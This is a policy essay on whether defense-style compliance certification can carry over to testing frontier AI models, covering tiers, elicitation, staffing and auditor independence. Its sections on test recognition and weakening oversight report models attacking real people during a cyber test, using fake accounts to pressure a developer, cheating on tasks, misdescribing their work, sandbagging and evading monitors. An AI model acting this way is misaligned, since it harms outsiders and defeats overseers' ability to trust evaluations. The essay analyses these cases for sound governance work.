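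The same act deals with testing separately. Section 1533 sets up a team to create a standard way of assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, say the act also creates a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on evaluating advanced AI. These provisions cover the Pentagon's own use of AI, so a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon would not have to follow them.

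## Whether compliance certification can be carried over to testing AI capabilities

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine existing audit regimes, including cybersecurity for Pentagon contractors, with the testing of advanced AI. They rated contractor cybersecurity low for both uncertainty about the risks and the cost of verifying a company's claims, and AI medium to high on both. Their measures were crude, since they judged uncertainty partly by the length of the relevant international standards, but later experience with AI testing mostly supports the ranking.

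CMMC and FedRAMP rely on conditions that their designers could largely take for granted. Few of these conditions fully hold for frontier AI models. In both programs, the tier is clear before anyone runs a test, and an assessor can mark each item in a written standard met or unmet. A network does not behave differently because an assessor is watching, and it changes slowly enough for the result to stay useful. The government can train more assessors, and it can refuse to buy from a company that fails.

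### When the test result sets the tier

A contractor that misjudges its own login system stays at the same CMMC level, whereas OpenAI's tiers depend largely on the company's own test results.

Suppose a law required outside testing only for models that their developers had placed in the top tier. If a developer's tests missed a model's ability to help build a weapon, the developer would put the model in a lower tier, exempting it from the outside testing most likely to catch the mistake.

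Suppose developers' own tests miss 2 of 10 dangerous models, so outside testers see only the other 8. If the outside testers miss 10 percent of the dangerous models they see, an average of 2.8 of the 10 go undetected. If they tested all 10, the average would be 1.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests decide what outsiders see | 2 + (8 × 0.10) | 2.8 |
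| As above, but outsiders miss only 5 percent | 2 + (8 × 0.05) | 2.4 |
| As in the top row, but developers miss only 1 | 1 + (9 × 0.10) | 1.9 |
| Outsiders test all 10 | 10 × 0.10 | 1.0 |

Halving developers' mistakes helps more than doubling outside testers' accuracy, because even perfectly accurate testers cannot catch a model they are never given to test.

The example probably overstates the benefit of universal testing a little. A model that its developer misjudges may be unusually hard to judge, so outside testers might miss it more than 10 percent of the time. If they missed half of the two difficult models, they would miss 1.8 models in total instead of 1. The example also leaves out harmless models, and the purpose of tiers is to avoid spending scarce testers' time on those.

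In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company found them in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic was searching for incidents, not testing capabilities, but it discovered the gap in its own search because it was preparing material for an outside organization.

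### Setting the tier some other way

The European and Californian tiers avoid this circularity because they depend on training compute instead of test results. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the AVERI paper, points out that this measure is getting less reliable. Early rules counted the compute used in a model's initial training, but subsequent reinforcement learning and the compute used while answering now matter more than they did. A small model trained on biological data could also be dangerous in biology while doing badly on general tests.

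A compute threshold can still be useful because it fails for different reasons than a developer's tests do. Outsiders could test every model that crossed the threshold or did badly in its developer's tests. If the threshold caught just one of the two missed models in the example, the total would then fall from 2.8 to 1.9.

Regulators could also use a predecessor's results to set a model's starting tier. Once one model reaches the top tier, its successors would start there too. This would work well for a line of models like OpenAI's Astra, but it would not catch the first dangerous model in a line, and a new developer's first model would have no predecessor.

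The most cautious option is to put every new frontier model in the top tier until an outside tester agrees to move it down. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that an audit at its lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the size at which California's strictest duties begin, $600,000 is 0.12 percent of revenue, so large developers would probably mind the delay more than the fee. The fee could be too much for a startup, so it would make sense to apply this default only above a compute threshold.

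### Standards that people are still writing

For dangerous AI abilities, nobody has produced a list like CMMC's 110 requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that no sufficiently detailed criteria are universally accepted, and that testers often don't state the line between passing and failing. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices for managing their risks. AISI wants to help developers agree on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements.

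Developers' own thresholds fill part of the gap, but they can change, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out. OpenAI's original framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative" and said it would keep refining them. This was honest, but an assessor would have had trouble holding the company to those thresholds.

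Publishing the test also works better in cybersecurity than in AI. A contractor that prepares for each of CMMC's 320 objectives becomes more secure, but a developer that trains its model on the test questions gets a better score without making the model safer. *Frontier AI Auditing* says companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on outside testers' material. A workable standard would therefore need to publish details such as which dangers testers look for and what happens to a model that fails, while keeping the questions secret.

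### How hard the tester tries

A CMMC assessor can check whether a company requires a second login factor by trying to log in without one. Testers have no such quick way to check whether an AI model can help a novice make a weapon. The result depends on how much effort they put into drawing out the model's abilities (elicitation). They might write better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, or fine-tune it (train it further on a particular task).

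*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities applies only to one test setup unless it comes with a description of how testers elicited those abilities. It cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools often succeed when testers support them better. Better access to tools also consistently improved models' performance in AISI's hacking tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

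This makes a bad result much more informative than a good one. A working cyberattack shows that the model can write one, while a failure shows only that it did not do so with those prompts and tools in the time available. A three-week audit at the lowest of AVERI's levels might find no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that such an audit could not detect abilities that require sophisticated elicitation.

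A regulator could at least check how much effort a developer put into eliciting its model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on how well they show that their elicitation matches what attackers could do. One framework scored 75 percent because it named several techniques and tied the developer's effort to attackers' resources, but the graders wanted specifics, such as how much computing power went into fine-tuning.

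A rule could require those specifics. For example, it could require a developer to give three biologists 200 hours each with a version of the model that had no safeguards. An assessor could easily check whether the developer had done this. The developer might still miss something, but it could no longer get a reassuring result by barely trying.

### Models that recognize a test

More realistic elicitation can make a test dangerous. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and gave it internet access because a real attacker would have it. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious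 Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less prominent problems.

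XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognized the test. A regulator would need to know which, because better training makes a model safer for everyone who encounters it, but a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test may behave as badly as older models after release.

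A small experiment in November 2026 illustrates the difficulty. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
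| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An assessor who saw only the 7 percent figure would think Fable 5.2 far more honest than its predecessor. The author did the work in a couple of days, covered only one such task, and calls the work very tentative. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 at first seemed to cheat almost never, but a closer look showed that it had sometimes misdescribed its own solutions.

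Anthropic uses tools that read its models' internal states to look for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools linked such awareness to a choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

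Awareness of being tested can make a model behave better or worse. Mythos 5 did harm after deciding that real people were simulated, while Fable 5.2 cheated less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. An assessor therefore can't correct for test awareness by lowering every model's score by the same amount. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even if the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has seen only good behavior.

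People also change their behavior for assessments. The owner of a machine shop could switch on two-factor login for the week of the assessment and switch it off afterwards, but would have to do so deliberately, and the login records may show it. A developer, by contrast, could honestly submit a model for testing without knowing that it behaves differently when it detects a test.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers have a weak incentive to look for sandbagging because they want low scores on these tests. UK AISI published an evaluation of ten detection methods in December 2025. AVERI expects auditors to investigate sandbagging from the second level of its framework up, so an audit at the lowest level could miss it.

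### Assessment tools that are getting weaker

Reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, has been one of the best ways to catch it misbehaving or gaming a test. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to forecast how oversight might change. Taylor summarized the finding online, writing that much of today's oversight rests on foundations that will probably erode without effective intervention.

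AISI followed this up with measurements from its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on December 2 that many properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

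Defense assessors' skills go out of date more slowly than AI evaluators' skills. An assessor who learns to read a company's activity logs can expect next year's logs to be about as informative. An AI evaluator trained in 2026 may find that a standard technique no longer works in 2027, so a certification scheme would have to keep retraining its evaluators and might have to make existing certificates expire sooner.

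### Results that go out of date in weeks

A CMMC Level 2 certificate lasts three years, but OpenAI released two versions of Astra and shelved a third between September and November 2026.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, even if the model itself doesn't change. The developer might connect the model to a new tool, loosen a filter or change the instructions the model receives with every request. An audit at AVERI's second level takes months, so a developer could replace a model before the auditors finish with it.

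AVERI proposes that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. Auditors could also compare a statistical signature of the model they tested with that of the product on sale. This approach is closer to FedRAMP's continuous monitoring than to CMMC's yearly affirmation. But there is no agreement on how big a change should trigger a new audit, and a model's behavior can shift gradually or subtly.

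### A few hundred specialists and a few developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people outside AI companies worked full-time on testing frontier models. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and AISI had more than 100 technical staff. At about the same time, CMMC had 633 certified assessors for roughly 80,000 companies. Only 12 AI companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues.

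This is a strong argument against expecting AI testing to suffer CMMC's shortage. Stein and colleagues also suggest that the small number of developers might allow public bodies to take part directly. UK AISI, a public body, has already tested more than 30 leading models in about two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Whether a few hundred people would be enough depends on how deeply they test. Stein and colleagues estimated that, if the risks are serious, expert attempts to make a model misbehave would take 10 to 100 people for a month. Thorough elicitation of its abilities would take as many again. If 12 developers each released four major models a year, there would be 48 to test:

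low estimate: 48 × 20 person-months ÷ 12 months = 80 full-time testers

high estimate: 48 × 200 person-months ÷ 12 months = 800 full-time testers

The existing workforce could manage the low estimate but probably not the high one. The staffing figures are rough and date from 2024, and the number of releases is invented. Even so, 48 assessments a year is a much easier target than the 26,700 that CMMC could eventually have needed.

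Training more testers would be slow, because some tests need people who understand both machine learning and a field such as biological weapons. Stein and colleagues used salaries to gauge how scarce the skills were, and found averages of $150,000 to $182,000 for deep-learning engineers, compared with about $120,000 for cybersecurity staff. AVERI suggests training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills.

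Outside testers also lack time and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* says testers rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often only days, and that many can do little more than send it questions and read the answers. As of January 2026, they had rarely if ever seen training data or a model's internal workings. Developers sometimes updated a model during testing, which invalidated the earlier results. CMMC suggests a remedy for the lack of access, since Pentagon contracts already oblige companies to let government assessors in.

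Relying on so few organizations is also risky. After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. If a law had required AISI's approval before release, developers might have had to wait, or the government might have needed to issue waivers like those the Pentagon planned to use for CMMC.

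The small number of developers also makes it harder for testers to be independent. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A testing firm with six equal clients would get about 17 percent from each. Testers also depend on developers' goodwill for access to the next model. The trial in Gujarat suggests that assigning and paying testers centrally could help, and this should be much easier to organize for a dozen developers than for 80,000 contractors.

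### Buyers with less power

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments use their buying power, as in CMMC, to require audits before they buy AI for areas such as health and defense. But it concedes that purchasing rules will not reach every developer. Some sell nothing to government, and the paper gives Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example of a company that may not prioritize selling to outsiders at all.

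A model can also do harm before anyone buys it. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a test, and a developer's own employees may use a powerful model for months before its release. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may not be the developer's customers, so they can't protect themselves by choosing another developer.

Insurers might supply some of the missing pressure by refusing to cover companies that use unaudited models. AVERI thinks this would work best for the ordinary business risks of using AI, and less well for the highly uncertain risks of developing a model. To control those development risks, a government would need a law that covers development as well as sales.

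### What carries over well

These problems mostly affect tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Defense-style certification is much better at establishing several other things a regulator would want to know about an AI company.

Compliance certification carries over most clearly to the security of model weights. The weights are computer files, so a company can protect them with many of the safeguards CMMC checks, including restricted access, multifactor login and activity logs. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic already has an outside certificate for its information security and that OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls. The threat resembles the one CMMC Level 3 addresses, because foreign governments have good reason to steal a leading model, and a thief could run it without the developer's safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* cautions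 that security testing specific to AI is far less mature than ordinary security auditing, and that withstanding a simulated attack does not prove a company could withstand a real government's hackers.

Outsiders can also check whether a developer follows its own procedures. Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review, which they distinguish from an adequacy review of whether the procedures are good enough. They suggest turning a company's safety framework into a list of controls and checking each one, much as a C3PAO does. Suppose a developer promises to finish its bioweapons tests before employees get access to a new model. If employees got access on May 1 and the tests ended on May 3, a reviewer needs no knowledge of biology to see that the developer broke its promise.

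Vague promises are harder to review. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", which the company cannot break. They suggest specifying when it would have to seek outside advice. But even a precise promise can be weak, so a company could pass every compliance review while following a framework that allows it to release dangerous models.

FedRAMP's system for announcing changes could be adapted to AI with only modest adjustments. A developer could tell testers and regulators in advance when it planned to retrain a model, remove a safeguard or give the model new tools, and report small fixes afterwards. It would be safer to let an outsider review a sample of the changes the developer calls minor, because some may affect the model's behavior more than the developer expects.

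Liability for false statements can also be carried over to AI testing, as long as the statements are specific. A developer might state that it gave testers the same model it sells, or that it did not change a threshold after seeing the results. A court can decide whether such a statement was true without solving the problem of elicitation. A court would have more trouble judging a claim like "our model cannot help anyone make a weapon", because a developer that tested badly might sincerely believe it. A rule covering reckless statements, like the one in the False Claims Act, would at least cover developers that made such a claim after hardly testing. Liability is an important addition to audits because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges, audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

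### Arguments over tiers and who should do the checking

The main argument for tiers is that close scrutiny is expensive. Audits at AVERI's highest levels could cost several million dollars a year, and its paper argues that cheaper audits are appropriate where a mistake would do less harm. Tiers also let governments start now, with methods that already work, while researchers develop better ones.

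A serious objection is that a shallow check can reassure people more than it should. In the "minimalist" compliance review described by Homewood and colleagues, an accounting firm would read public documents and organization charts. The developer would announce that a review had taken place and would not have to delay any release until the findings were ready. It could advertise the review even though outsiders learned almost nothing from it, and people could misread "audited" as easily as they misread "FedRAMP authorization".

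Audits can also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An outside reviewer with access to model weights would be an attractive target for spies. That risk is a good reason to inspect the reviewers' own security, as DIBCAC does with C3PAOs, and to limit how many people see the most sensitive material. It is a weaker reason to do without reviewers, who may also find security gaps the developer has missed.

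Experts disagree about whether public bodies or private firms should do the testing and auditing. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that involve critical risks and need access to a model's internal workings. They would leave most security and governance audits, and simple tests of a model's answers, to private firms under public supervision. They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU could need hundreds of employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* favors a private auditing industry with public oversight, partly because governments struggle to match private salaries.

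The two proposals are fairly similar, because AVERI also expects governments to take part at its highest level. Stein and colleagues' division fits the evidence better because private firms already know how to check login systems and compare dates with promises, while tests for weapons-related abilities require secrets that a government may not want to share with a company's paid auditor. But their nine cases describe who audits each industry, not how well the audits work. Public testers can also make mistakes, as AISI's own incident showed.
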